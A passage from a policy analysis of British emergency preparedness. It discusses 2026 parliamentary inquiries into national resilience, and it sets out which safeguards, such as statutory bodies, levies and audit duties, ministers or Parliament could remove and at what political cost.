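| Testing | Regular exercises, with published lessons | Legal duty on public and private organisations to run stress tests |

The first inquiry had some effect. Governments brought back a ministerial sub-committee on resilience and began making an annual statement, both close to what the inquiry had proposed. But inquiry committees like these dissolve once they have reported, so their members can't call the minister back a year later to ask about the other proposals.

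Timing made this worse in 2026. The House of Lords' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) records the committee questioning Dame Angela Eagle, then security minister, on 16 July. Burnham became prime minister four days later, and by October Dan Jarvis was security minister. Hargreaves, the official who appeared with Eagle, had also given evidence to the 2021 inquiry, so he offered the two committees a continuity that no minister did. His exact post is unclear because the transcript calls him director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which had been split in 2022.

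The committees disagreed about whether resilience needs its own minister. The 2026 committee thought the existing arrangements lacked seniority, according to LBC. A minister with no other job would have more time for resilience and be clearly responsible for it. But Letwin's doubt about money still applies, and a prime minister could abolish the post at the next reshuffle. The proposed permanent official would probably last longer than the minister, though recent permanent secretaries have often left early too.

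The National's *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'* (2026) reports that the committee also wanted a "coherent UK resilience strategy" within six months. The Resilience Action Plan was then only 16 months old. Critics outside government can therefore give new ministers a respectable reason to start again, which is the habit those critics complain about. The committee had a fair argument for a rewrite, since it found that existing plans dealt badly with simultaneous emergencies. If ministers accept that argument, they should say what will happen to each unfinished commitment in the present plan.

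The government has said little so far. A Cabinet Office spokesperson quoted in LondonLovesBusiness' *‘Britain is dangerously exposed’* promised to review the recommendations and pointed to more than £1 billion of investment in pandemic security and the home defence exercise planned for 2027.

### Who could undo each protection

The table shows who would have to act to remove each protection in Britain. The political damage from doing so is an estimate, and it would be greater soon after an emergency.

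| Protection | Who could undo it | Likely political cost |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-year grant or ring-fence | The chancellor or the department's minister | Low: mainly complaints from those who lose money |
| Fund paid for by a levy | Parliament | Moderate for raiding the fund, low for cutting the levy |
| Duty to publish a plan | Parliament, though ministers can publish a weak plan | Moderate for repeal, very low for a weak plan |
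| Duty to deliver | Parliament | High if the public knows the target |
| Chief risk officer or resilience minister | The prime minister | Low, unless the person resigns in protest |
| Statutory body | Parliament, though ministers can ignore it or cut its budget | Moderate for abolition, low for the rest |
| Assurance panels | The Cabinet Office | Very low |
| Permanent joint committee | Either House, by withdrawing from it | Moderate, since MPs and peers would object |

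A statute makes a public body harder to abolish, but a government with a majority can still do it. An Act of Parliament had created England's Health Protection Agency, so the coalition government needed another Act, in 2012, to abolish it, and had to defend the decision in Parliament. The agency's successor, Public Health England, was part of the health department and could be replaced without an Act. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, announced in August 2020, during the pandemic, that he would replace it.

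Ministers find it easier to ignore an independent body than to abolish it. In September 2022 Liz Truss's chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent statutory forecaster. Government borrowing costs jumped, and he and Truss were out of office within five weeks. The tax cuts would have worried investors anyway, but the missing forecast made things worse. There is no market in national preparedness, so a minister who ignored a warning about stockpiles would face no such immediate consequences.

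The more firmly a protection binds ministers, the more harm it does if the plan is wrong. A legal duty to hold a fixed quantity of antiviral drugs could stay in force after the evidence no longer showed that the drugs were useful. Parliament could let ministers change the quantity after taking published expert advice, and make the duty expire unless Parliament voted to renew it. The renewal date should fall at least a year after the latest possible date for the next election, so that new ministers have time to understand the duty.

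Britain may not need a new body to get regular checks. The National Audit Office already has legal independence, access to government papers and a head whom ministers can't dismiss. The House of Lords' *National Resilience Committee* transcript shows that two of its directors were among the first witnesses before the 2026 committee. The office could report once in each Parliament on which resilience commitments departments had kept, changed or dropped, including those made by earlier governments. The auditors choose their own subjects, so MPs would have to persuade them to do this rather than order them to. The auditors would also need outside scientists to judge whether the plans were any good.
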